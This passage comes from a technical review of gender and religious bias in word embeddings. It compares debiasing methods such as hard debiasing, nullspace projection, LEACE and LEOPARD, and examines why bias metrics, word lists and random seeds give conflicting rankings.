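Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to man–woman may still be biased with respect to policeman–policewoman, because the two difference vectors can differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a few pairs. Their result is therefore compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's. The theorem also does not apply to the similarity between "nurse" and words such as "caregiver" and "receptionist", and "nurse" could appear mostly with those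 words even in a text where it appeared equally often with "man" and "woman".

Schröder and colleagues also object that the recovered groups may reflect relations that have nothing to do with gender, such as types of occupation that happen to coincide with stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg's own examples make this plausible. Their male-leaning words include "rookie", "journeyman", "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", most of which suggest sport. Their female-leaning words include "bra", "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew". An embedding with no gender bias would still place sports words together, so clustering would recover much of the original labelling. It is also debatable whether all these words, "breastfeeding" for example, should be neutral.

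The distinction between gender and topic matters more for ranking debiasing methods than for judging harm. A hiring program that penalises words about sewing may disadvantage women whether the embedding links those words to gender or only to a topic. But a debiasing method should not score lower for keeping sports words together, because embeddings are meant to group related words.

A control could separate the two explanations:

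1. Sort the words by topic, using a source other than the embedding, such as a thesaurus.
2. Within each topic, train a classifier to recover the words' original lean.
3. Compare its accuracy with guessing. If only topic had survived debiasing, accuracy within a topic would fall to chance. If gender had survived, it would stay higher.

Choosing the topics would be the hard part. "Medicine" is too broad, because a classifier could separate midwifery from surgery by subject. Very narrow topics may contain only words biased in the same direction.

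He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, provide the mathematics for such a control, although they study images. They distinguish what a known label reveals about a sensitive attribute from what the vectors add to it. Applied to words, the label is the topic and the attribute is the lean. Let β be the share of male-leaning words that belong to a topic minus the share of female-leaning words that do. If the two groups are equally large, the accuracy available from knowing the topic alone is

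1/2 + |β| / 2

Suppose that 60% of male-leaning words and 10% of female-leaning words were about sport. Then β would be 0.5, and a rule that labeled every sports word male and every other word female would be right 75% of the time. β would have to be 0.78 for such a rule to match the 88.88% accuracy of Gonen and Goldberg's classifier after hard debiasing. No single topic is likely to separate the words that well, but many smaller topics together might.

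None of Gonen and Goldberg, Hall Maudslay and colleagues, or Kenna ran this control, but the names intervention provides indirect evidence. Swapping names and pronouns leaves the topic of a text almost unchanged, so clusters based purely on topic should have remained. The fall of 49% suggests that gendered contexts caused a good part of the clustering. The rest could come from topic, or from gender that the swaps missed.

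### Removing whatever a linear classifier can find

If one direction does not capture all the gender information, a method can remove several. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which Kenneweg and colleagues tested on sentence vectors. The method starts with words labelled by their original lean and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels. A linear classifier uses a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so for two groups it relies on a single direction. The method then removes that direction from every word, as hard debiasing removes g. This makes the classifier useless, but a newly trained one may find another direction that works, so the method repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

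Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing the directions learned in ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between gendered word pairs, lowered it only to 80.7%.

The method also did well on most of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The match between clusters and gender dropped from 100% to 0.31%, and the three WEAT tests with names were no longer significant. But the clustering result is partly circular, because the method removed the directions that predict the same kind of labels the test is meant to recover. Bias by neighbours is a more independent check, and on it the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of the remaining correlation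 may reflect topic. "Chemist" could still count as male by its neighbours because it is close to other scientific professions that leaned male before debiasing.

*LEACE* (2023) later showed that so many rounds are unnecessary. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. When the averages are equal, the predictor has the same average output for every group, and variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss (for the usual convex loss functions). With two groups, removing one direction is therefore enough.

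LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − average x)

From right to left, the formula centres the vector, rescales the space with W so that the data vary equally in all directions, and uses P to pick out the part that correlates with the group labels. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. The groups here are the labelled target words. SAME also uses a difference of averages, but between attribute words such as "he" and "she", so a SAME score of zero does not imply this guarantee.

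*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares iterative nullspace projection with a simpler method that equalises the group averages in one projection. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed words' nearest neighbours less, but the 35 rounds produced better WEAT scores. The paper expresses doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias, since most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed to detect gender. A better WEAT score might therefore reflect general changes to the embedding space rather than the removal of gender.

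### What the linear guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds exactly for the words used to fit the method, and only approximately for others. It also concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and another has 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, so the guarantee applies. But a rule that assigns negative values to the first group and positive values to the second gets four of the six right. A classifier trained in the usual way on these data would not find this rule, because the large errors on the other two values would add too much to the loss.

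Two groups can also have the same average embedding over the whole vocabulary but different averages within each topic. He and colleagues prove that when topic and group are associated, a method cannot equalise the averages both overall and within topics unless it also removes the linear information about topic. In their tests on celebrity photographs, LEACE left the sensitive attribute recoverable within subgroups for all four image models.

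Something similar may explain a result in the *LEACE* paper, which used BERT vectors of short biographies to predict people's professions. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. Erasure had equalised the average vectors for men and women across all biographies, whereas the gap compares men and women within each profession.

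Nonlinear classifiers are the largest exception. If one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −2 and 2, both average zero, but their absolute values separate them perfectly. Real embeddings contain patterns like this. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of debiasing, a small neural network still recovered gender from GloVe with 85.0% accuracy, while a support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors. The researchers would have concluded that the gender information was gone if they had used only the support vector machine.

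Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested erasure against classifiers that use kernels, similarity functions that let a classifier draw curved boundaries of a particular type. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier recovered gender from GloVe and BERT vectors with over 99% accuracy. An erasure method they designed around a kernel protected the vectors against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

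More recent methods come close to blocking at least one kind of nonlinear classifier. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It looks for a projection that makes the entire distribution of vectors, not just the average, the same for each group. Its "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first. The researchers compared LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, on 21,996 GloVe words labelled as male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral. They trained small neural networks to recover the labels, and measured usefulness as the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements for 196 word pairs.

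| Embedding | Accuracy, male or female | Accuracy, three labels | Correlation with human similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 36.4% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 36.1% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.64 |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | – |

All three methods bring the networks close to guessing and make the embedding somewhat less useful. The cascaded version of LEOPARD appears to reduce usefulness the least, but the differences are uncertain because the test has only 196 word pairs. The labels again come from projections on a gender direction in the original embedding, so the table shows only that the methods hid those particular labels from that type of network.

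Recovery tests, like WEAT's effect size, depend more on the pattern of a bias than on its size. If a method shrank every word's lean to a tenth, a linear classifier could multiply its weight for that direction by ten and separate the groups as well as before. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also report the minimum description length, which measures how hard the labels are for a classifier to recover. It rises from 0.1 kilobits for the original embedding to 25.3 for FaRM, 27.9 for KRaM and 30.4 for cascaded LEOPARD. By this measure KRaM hides gender better than FaRM, although the networks distinguished male from female words slightly more accurately after KRaM.

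## Do different metrics put debiasing methods in the same order?

Different metrics often put debiasing methods in different orders. Several studies have scored the same methods on the same embedding with more than one metric, and in most of them, at least one method scores better than another on one metric but worse on a different one. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, had already complained that researchers evaluated debiasing models "inconsistently and non-rigorously".

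Some reversals will happen by chance. Three methods form three pairs, and four methods form six. Two unrelated metrics would reverse half the pairs on average, but they would also rank three methods identically one time in six, so a single comparison of this size cannot establish much.

### One method at different strengths

Kresin and colleagues experimented on GloVe, word2vec and fastText, which resembles word2vec. They removed the first k principal components, so each value of k is in effect a separate debiasing method. They recorded Direct Bias, WEAT and two measures of damage. Vector displacement is the average distance between a word's vector before and after debiasing, and neighbour stability is the share of its nearest neighbours that a word keeps.

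| Measure | Effect of removing more components | Setting with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Bias | Drops sharply with the first, then stays near zero | Any k from 1 upwards, almost a tie |
| WEAT difference | Moves up and down | Differs between embeddings |
| Vector displacement | Grows at every step | k = 0 |
| Neighbour stability | Declines overall | Low k |

WEAT results sometimes justify removing a second component, but Direct Bias results do not. The two metrics can give different results because WEAT also depends on the direction between the two target groups, as Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* points out. Kresin and colleagues conclude that no level of debiasing is best for every metric and embedding.

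The steady growth in displacement is less of a discovery than it seems. If u₁ to uₖ are the removed components, a word with vector v moves by

√((v · u₁)² + … + (v · uₖ)²)

Removing each further component adds a squared term to the sum that gives the distance a word moves, so this distance can never shrink, whether the removed information was harmful or useful. Neighbour stability is better evidence of damage, because a word can move without losing its neighbours.

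Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, varied the strength of SoftWEAT, a method for reducing bias among several groups. SoftWEAT moves only the words for each group and their nearest neighbours, in a direction chosen to lower WEAT. A setting called λ, from 0 to 1, controls how far they move. For religious bias, the WEAT score improved up to λ = 0.6 and then worsened. MAC was better at higher values, and RNSB tended to be slightly better at lower ones. A user tuning SoftWEAT would therefore choose a middle value using WEAT, a high one using MAC and a low one using RNSB. But the RNSB scores differed by at most 0.031, and RNSB trains a new classifier on each run, so its slightly better scores at low values may be noise.

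### Hard against soft debiasing

Fersini and colleagues compared hard and soft debiasing on three embeddings with four metrics. For WEAT, RNSB and the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), the table below shows the number of word lists on which each method scores better. For SemBias, it shows the share of stereotyped answers, where lower is better.

| Metric | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
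| WEAT, 7 tests | Hard 6, soft 1 | Hard 6, tied 1 | Hard 4, soft 3 |
| RNSB, 7 tests | Hard 3, soft 4 | Hard 4, soft 3 | Hard 6, soft 1 |
| ECT, 12 lists | Hard 10, soft 1, tied 1 | Hard 11, tied 1 | Hard 9, soft 1, tied 2 |
| SemBias | Hard 11.6%, soft 10.2% | Hard 6.1%, soft 4.8% | Hard 7.9%, soft 7.7% |

On word2vec, WEAT and the ECT rank hard debiasing first, while RNSB and SemBias rank soft debiasing first. On the other two embeddings, every metric except SemBias ranks hard debiasing first. Of the six possible pairs of metrics, the two metrics give opposite orders in four pairs on word2vec and in three on each of the other embeddings.

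Many of the gaps between hard and soft debiasing are small. The SemBias results differ by about six questions out of 440 on word2vec and fastText, and by one on GloVe. Five of the seven WEAT differences on GloVe are 0.05 or less. Hard debiasing leads more consistently on the ECT, except on the list of women's roles, where the GloVe score is 0.736 after hard debiasing and 0.923 after soft. But on WEAT's test of men's and women's roles, which probably uses much the same words, hard debiasing scores better on all three embeddings.

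After debiasing, one metric can even show less bias while another shows more. For career and family words in word2vec, hard debiasing cut the WEAT score from 0.35 to 0.03 but raised RNSB from 0.0059 to 0.0065. The same thing happened in fastText.

### Three or four methods at once

Schlender and Spanakis also compared SoftWEAT with hard debiasing and Conceptor debiasing, which dampens the directions associated with a bias instead of deleting them. All three methods targeted bias among Christianity, Islam and Judaism. In their results, lower is better for both WEAT and the distance of MAC from 1:

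| Embedding | Metric | Before | Hard | Conceptor | SoftWEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | WEAT | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.171 | 0.316 |
| word2vec | MAC, distance from 1 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.004 | 0.078 |
| GloVe | WEAT | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.410 |
| GloVe | MAC, distance from 1 | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.0003 | 0.119 |
| ConceptNet | WEAT | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.303 | 0.836 |
| ConceptNet | MAC, distance from 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0062 | 0.0030 | 0.0137 |

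WEAT ranks hard debiasing first, Conceptor second and SoftWEAT third on every embedding, and Schlender and Spanakis report the same order for RNSB. MAC ranks Conceptor first on every embedding, but puts SoftWEAT ahead of hard debiasing on word2vec and GloVe and behind it on ConceptNet. MAC therefore reverses WEAT's order for two of the three pairs of methods on word2vec and GloVe, and for one pair on ConceptNet.

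Schlender and Spanakis suggest that hard debiasing may introduce new bias that only MAC detects. A simpler explanation is that MAC doesn't measure which group a word is closer to, and Conceptor debiasing may lower a word's similarity to every group. They recommend Conceptor debiasing because it does well on all three metrics, but this depends on trusting MAC. Without MAC, hard debiasing would come first on every embedding.

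Even a single metric can give conflicting orders. Kaneko and Bollegala compared their dictionary-based method with three others on GloVe, including GP-GloVe, their own earlier method for preserving legitimate gender information. Two of the WEAT tests concern gender:

| Embedding | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GloVe | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Hard debiasing | −0.40 | −0.11 |
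| GN-GloVe | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| GP-GloVe | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Dictionary-based | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Ranked by distance from zero, the methods are in the order GN-GloVe, GP-GloVe, dictionary-based, hard for mathematics, and hard, GP-GloVe, dictionary-based, GN-GloVe for science. Five of the six pairs reverse order, all except GP-GloVe and the dictionary-based method. Two random orders of four methods would differ at least this much one time in six, so the result doesn't show that the two tests systematically rank methods in opposite orders. It does show that a claim that one method is "better on WEAT" has to name the test.

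On a larger GloVe embedding, the dictionary-based method raised the effect size from 0.43 to 0.82 for mathematics and from 1.21 to 1.44 for science, which would count as amplified bias. But the share of stereotyped answers on SemBias fell from 12.0% to 11.4%, a drop of about three questions. On word2vec and fastText, both metrics improved.

### What averaging does to a disagreement

Researchers often average conflicting scores, and *WEFE* sets out a procedure for doing so. Its queries combine words for social groups, such as women and men, with words for topics, such as science and arts.

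1. Choose a set of queries, and split any query that has more word lists than the metric accepts.
2. Score every embedding on every query.
3. For each embedding, average the absolute values of its scores, then rank the embeddings by this average.
4. Repeat for each metric, and calculate how closely the rankings correlate.

The procedure averages over queries but keeps the metrics separate, so readers can see where the metrics disagree. However, one chart stacks each embedding's ranks, which in effect adds them up. The *WEFE* software library, described in a 2025 paper, now covers debiasing methods as well as metrics.

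The original study ranked seven embeddings on 25 queries about gender, ethnicity and religion with four metrics: RNSB, WEAT's effect size, WEAT's unstandardised test statistic, and relative norm distance (RND), which compares how far topic words lie from the average vectors of two groups. It reports high correlations between the metrics for gender and much weaker ones for ethnicity and religion. But even for gender, the WEAT statistic and RNSB put 7 of the 21 pairs of embeddings in opposite orders. For religion, the WEAT statistic and RND disagree on the order of 12 of the 21 pairs.

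One of the seven embeddings was a hard-debiased version of another, the Google News word2vec. Lower scores are better on all four metrics:

| Queries | Version | WEAT statistic | WEAT effect size | RND | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Original | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Gender | Hard-debiased | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Religion | Original | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Religion | Hard-debiased | 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
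| All 25 | Original | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| All 25 | Hard-debiased | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

For religion, the debiased version ranks one place below the original on both forms of WEAT but above it on RND and RNSB. The overall scores don't show this disagreement, because there the debiased version ranks above the original on all four metrics.

The method of averaging also affects the order. The debiased version ranks fourth of the seven embeddings for ethnicity and sixth for religion, but its very low gender score puts it first on the overall WEAT statistic. Averaging its ranks instead, with equal weight for each query, would put it fifth.

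The invented methods P and Q illustrate a further problem with averaging over metrics. P, which left a skew, ranks first by both versions of WEAT, while Q, which left a faint stereotype, ranks first by Direct Bias and SAME.

| Metrics averaged | Average rank of P | Average rank of Q |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size, Direct Bias | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| The same two and the unstandardised WEAT | 1.33 | 1.67 |
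| The same two and SAME | 1.67 | 1.33 |

P and Q leave entirely different kinds of bias, but the tie in the first row makes them look interchangeable. In the other rows, the winner depends on which kind of metric appears twice. Averaging ranks one method above the other here only by giving one kind of bias more weight, and the average rank doesn't show this.

An average rank can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose P beats Q on three metrics and Q beats P on two, so P leads with an average rank of 1.4 to Q's 1.6. Now add a method R that comes last on the first three metrics and between Q and P on the other two. P's average becomes 1.8 and Q's stays at 1.6, so Q now leads, although neither embedding has changed. Research on language models uses such averages. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) ranks eight methods on each benchmark and averages the ranks, and *GRADIEND*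 (2025) combines ranks on two bias metrics because earlier results were inconsistent.

Averaging the amount of improvement also has a drawback, because the average can be far from the result on every metric. Schlender and Spanakis report that Conceptor debiasing reduced measured religious bias in word2vec by an average of 82%, which matches an average over their three metrics. The same calculation for hard debiasing gives about 69%, although the reduction was nearly 100% on WEAT and RNSB and 6% on MAC.

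Averaging several metrics helps when they measure the same thing with independent errors, because the errors partly cancel. Work on language models suggests that metrics often don't meet this condition. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten large models. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07). Adding six weaker models made several tests more reliable but didn't bring their rankings into agreement. This suggests that the tests measure different things, though the study was too small to rule out weak agreement. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared two approaches to measuring anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes. One checks which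 of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and the other checks whether the model infers a stereotype from a person's identity. The two approaches correlated weakly (R² of at most 0.328), and only 5 of 28 pairs of inference-based metrics had an R² above 0.5. Debiasing with tweets lowered the probability score in all nine models but raised the main inference score in three. Still, if 50 is the ideal score on both metrics, the order of debiasing with tweets and debiasing with news articles differed between the metrics in only two of the nine models. Metrics that correlate weakly across models can therefore still put two debiasing methods in the same order.

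### When usefulness reverses the order

A method that leaves less bias and does less damage than another is better however a user weighs the two. When one method leaves less bias but does more damage, the order depends on how much damage the user will accept. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, for example, GN-GloVe did better than Hard-GloVe on SemBias but worse on analogies.

*WEFE* found a similar reversal. Hard-debiased word2vec beat the original on all four overall bias scores but ranked fifth on a benchmark of word similarity and analogy tests, where the original ranked third. Ranks don't show how large the loss was, but it may have been small, because hard debiasing barely changed similarity and analogy scores in Bolukbasi and colleagues' own tests.

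Measures of usefulness can also disagree with each other. Kaneko and Bollegala found that dictionary-based debiasing of fastText made its similarity scores match human ratings better on every benchmark, with the score on one benchmark rising from 64.4 to 67.0. But accuracy on the two analogy tests fell from 83.9% to 80.5% and from 87.1% to 85.7%. Whether debiasing appears to have improved the embedding therefore depends on which type of test a researcher reports.

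Even on SemBias alone, the order of two methods can depend on whether a paper emphasises the share of stereotyped answers or the share of correct ones. In Fersini and colleagues' fastText results, soft debiasing had the lowest share of stereotyped answers, but it also reduced the share of correct answers from 91.1% to 77.7%, while hard debiasing reduced it to 82.0%.

It is sometimes unclear whether a lower score means less bias or a loss of meaning. Kaneko and Bollegala treat the WEAT tests for flowers and insects, and for musical instruments and weapons, as measuring biases that debiasing should reduce. Their method has the lowest scores on both, with the flower test falling from 0.89 to 0.74. But most people find flowers more pleasant than insects, and the association harms no social group. If a good embedding should preserve it, hard debiasing, which scored 0.97, did better than their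 method on this test.

*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* finds that two measures of what debiasing preserves conflict. It compares three ways of removing associations with warmth and competence from vectors for combined gender and racial identities. Subtraction subtracts the same bias vector from every word, linear projection removes each word's whole component along the bias direction, and partial projection removes less. The study calls its coherence measure the ECT, but this version compares word rankings before and after debiasing rather than rankings for two groups. A score of 1 means the order did not change. The quality score is the share of analogies the embedding completes correctly.

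| Embedding | Measure | Subtraction | Linear projection | Partial projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Coherence | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9996 |
| word2vec | Quality | 0.0313 | 0.0304 | 0.0200 |
| GloVe | Coherence | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9993 |
| GloVe | Quality | 0.1220 | 0.1225 | 0.0871 |
| ConceptNet | Coherence | 0.9983 | 0.9982 | 0.9985 |
| ConceptNet | Quality | 0.1148 | 0.1406 | 0.1252 |

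Partial projection is best on coherence for all three embeddings and worst on quality for word2vec and GloVe. On each embedding, the two metrics rank two of the three pairs of methods in opposite orders. The coherence scores are all so close to 1 that their order hardly matters. Partial projection's loss of quality on GloVe is larger, from about 12% of analogies to 9%. Neither metric measures how much bias is left, and an embedding that had not been debiased would get a perfect coherence score.

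## How far do word lists, sampling and implementation change the result?

A metric's score for an embedding can vary with the word lists, how the vectors were obtained and how the metric was coded. These choices can change a ranking only if they move the methods' scores by different amounts. For example, suppose lower scores are better and the best method leads the runner-up by 0.05. A new word list that adds 0.10 to only the best method's score reverses their order, while one that adds 0.10 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Most studies of the problem measured how far scores move and did not compare debiasing methods, so how often rankings reverse in practice is largely unknown.

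### Changing the gender pair

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding using ten gender pairs, one at a time. The pairs included she–he, woman–man, gal–guy and Mary–John. They tested three metrics:

- the word association s, which they treat as equivalent to Direct Bias when there is only one pair
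- RIPA, which projects a word's vector on the direction between the two words of the pair
- a neighbourhood score like Gonen and Goldberg's, here the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean female minus the share that lean male

For each metric, they checked whether the ten pairs gave a profession the same direction of bias. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also counted how often changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation, calculated from the scores of 48,088 common words.

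| Metric | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved the score by one standard deviation or more |
|---|---|---|
| Word association s | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.29 | 71% |

With s or RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction of gender bias for all ten word pairs. "Surgeon", for example, scored as male on RIPA with she–he but as female with woman–man. The percentages in the last column are surprisingly high, since two independent draws from a normal distribution differ by at least one standard deviation only 48% of the time. Professions probably vary more than ordinary words do, which would make differences of that size more common among them.

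Changing a word's form can also change the result. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Across 230 professions, the average agreement on direction for s was 0.46 between a word and its plural, and only 0.29 between a word and its capitalized version. Some of these reversals probably involve words with so little lean that a tiny change alters the sign. But the metrics also performed poorly on 26 animal names, such as "lioness" and "rooster", whose gender is part of their meaning. Agreement between s and the correct gender was 0.54 with she–he and only 0.08 with female–male.

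Zhang and colleagues used one embedding and did not debias it, so they did not test a ranking. Reversals for single words can also cancel out in an average over hundreds of professions. A gender pair can still treat two methods unequally if one of them has removed the direction that the pair defines. In the Google News embedding, the difference vectors of the ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 with each other. Suppose that the he–she and man–woman directions have this cosine, and that an occupation has a projection of 0.10 on each. Removing the he–she component also changes the projection on man–woman, which becomes

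0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05

Removing the man–woman component has the same effect on he–she. Ignoring the slight change from rescaling the vectors, the remaining projections are

| Pair used in the metric | After removing he–she | After removing man–woman |
|---|---|---|
| he–she | 0 | 0.05 |
| man–woman | 0.05 | 0 |

Each method gets a perfect score on its own pair and loses on the other, so whoever picks the pair also picks the winner.

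### Choosing attribute words to get a result

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose attribute words deliberately to show that WEAT could support opposite conclusions about the same embedding. They compared "door" with "curtain":

| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | WEAT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0 | "Door" is more male |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0 | "Door" is more female |
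| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |

The p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, because two target words can be split in only two ways. The p-value must therefore be 0 or 0.5 if ties don't count, and 0.5 or 1 if they do. The usual WEAT tests have at least eight words in each target set, so reversing their results would require attribute words that shift many target words at once. The example shows that attribute words can reverse a small association, but a strong one, such as that between men's names and career words, would be much harder to reverse. The example also doesn't bear directly on rankings, because nearly every embedding scores 2 or −2 when each target set has only one word.

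Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA, the relational inner product association, as a replacement. For a word w and a single pair (x, y),

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

When there are several word pairs, RIPA uses the first principal component, as Direct Bias does. Unlike Direct Bias, it keeps the sign and does not scale w to length one, because a vector's length can contain information. Under idealised conditions, the RIPA score in a skip-gram embedding is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable w is near x than near y, which allows comparison between an embedding and its training text. For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse", the average gender association rose from 0.253 in the text of Wikipedia to 0.450 in an embedding trained on it. For 200 neutral words, it barely changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding.

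RIPA was also supposed to depend less on the choice of pair. Pairs with roughly the same difference vector should give roughly the same score, so replacing man–woman with king–queen should have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made this substitution, the direction of bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions. The mathematical argument may still be right, but the difference vectors of real gender pairs are not similar enough for it to apply. The choice of pair affected the results more than the choice between RIPA and s. When both metrics used the same pair, they agreed with each other on direction far better (an average kappa of 0.83) than either metric agreed with itself across the ten pairs.

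Word lists can also change the debiasing method itself. Hard debiasing needs a list of gender-specific words to leave alone, and Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the original list with a rule of their own. The rule debiases a word only if its projection on a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, is larger than its projection on the gender direction. Among strongly gendered analogies, the results were

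| Choice of words to debias | Appropriate analogies preserved | Stereotyped analogies preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| New rule | 94.9% | 36.7% |

The projection was the same in both cases. The test may favour the new rule, which uses stereotyped analogies to decide what to debias, but the gap is very large. If a study ranks "hard debiasing" below another method, the cause may therefore be a fault in the word list rather than in the projection.

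### What published word lists contain

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. Some lists contain the bias they are meant to detect. For example, one list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", which would produce a female association in almost any embedding.

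To see how much the lists matter, researchers trained word2vec on newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and two genres of book reviews, using 20 resampled versions of each collection. In one experiment, they measured how close six lists of female words were to the average vector of a set of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in the one trained on reviews of history and biography. Some lists therefore showed a large difference between the genres, while others showed no significant difference.

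This is direct evidence that a word list can affect two embeddings unequally. It doesn't show how often the ranking of debiasing methods would change, because Antoniak and Mimno deliberately left debiasing out of their study. Two debiased versions of one embedding also have more in common than embeddings trained on different genres, so the effect on them may be smaller. The six lists also varied in quality. One contains "baker", "counselor", "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are poor substitutes for "she" and "her".

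Some pairs of word lists barely distinguish the groups they are meant to represent. Antoniak and Mimno calculated the direction between two lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933, and one pair of female and male lists scored 0.909. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans, which both included "Harris" and "Robinson", scored only 0.050. A bias score based on those surnames would be mostly noise, and so would a ranking of debiasing methods based on that score.

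The order of the words in a list can also matter, because metrics and debiasing methods that rely on principal components need matched pairs, such as man–woman and he–she. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender words so that the pairs no longer matched, the single dominant component disappeared. But when they shuffled words about social class, the first component explained more of the variation than it did with the original pairs, so obvious pairings don't always give the clearest direction. A separate replication, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), reproduced most of Antoniak and Mimno's results.

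### Three kinds of reliability

Training an embedding involves random choices, such as the starting values of the vectors, so two runs on the same text give different results. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used three concepts from measurement theory to find out how much this and other choices matter:

- **Test-retest reliability** is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. They retrained each embedding with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices.
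- **Inter-rater consistency** is whether different judges agree. The judges here are the metrics.
- **Internal consistency** is whether the parts of one test point the same way. The parts are the words in a list or the gender pairs.

One study trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two training programs, 192 in total. It scored them with 23 gender pairs and the same three metrics as Zhang and colleagues.

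| Kind of reliability | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | Random seed | Above 0.6, which they consider acceptable, for most words and pairs with all three metrics |
| Inter-rater | Metric | Low for most words and pairs |
| Internal | Words in a list, or gender pairs | Mostly 0.7 or higher, also acceptable, but dependent on the text and the list |

The choice of metric made little difference to test-retest reliability, explaining only 0.4% of the variation between words. Frequent words and words with stable vectors had more reliable scores. Internal consistency depended more on the subject of the training text. WEAT's mathematics words had consistent scores in embeddings trained on a Reddit forum about science, but often not in those trained on a forum about history. When scores are inconsistent, their average is harder to interpret because they may not reflect the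 same thing.

The low inter-rater consistency seems to conflict with the study's finding that scores from different metrics correlated strongly across words, from 0.836 between RIPA and the neighbourhood score to 0.923 between RIPA and s. The likely explanation is that the two statistics measure different kinds of agreement. Correlation measures whether the metrics agree on which words are more biased, while inter-rater consistency measures whether they agree on which gender pairs produce higher scores for a single word. Consistency is also sensitive to scale. In the Google News embedding, the neighbourhood score had about eight times the spread of s, and at that ratio even two perfectly correlated metrics would have a consistency of only 0.24. Du and colleagues refer to normalised magnitudes, so they may have rescaled the scores before calculating consistency.

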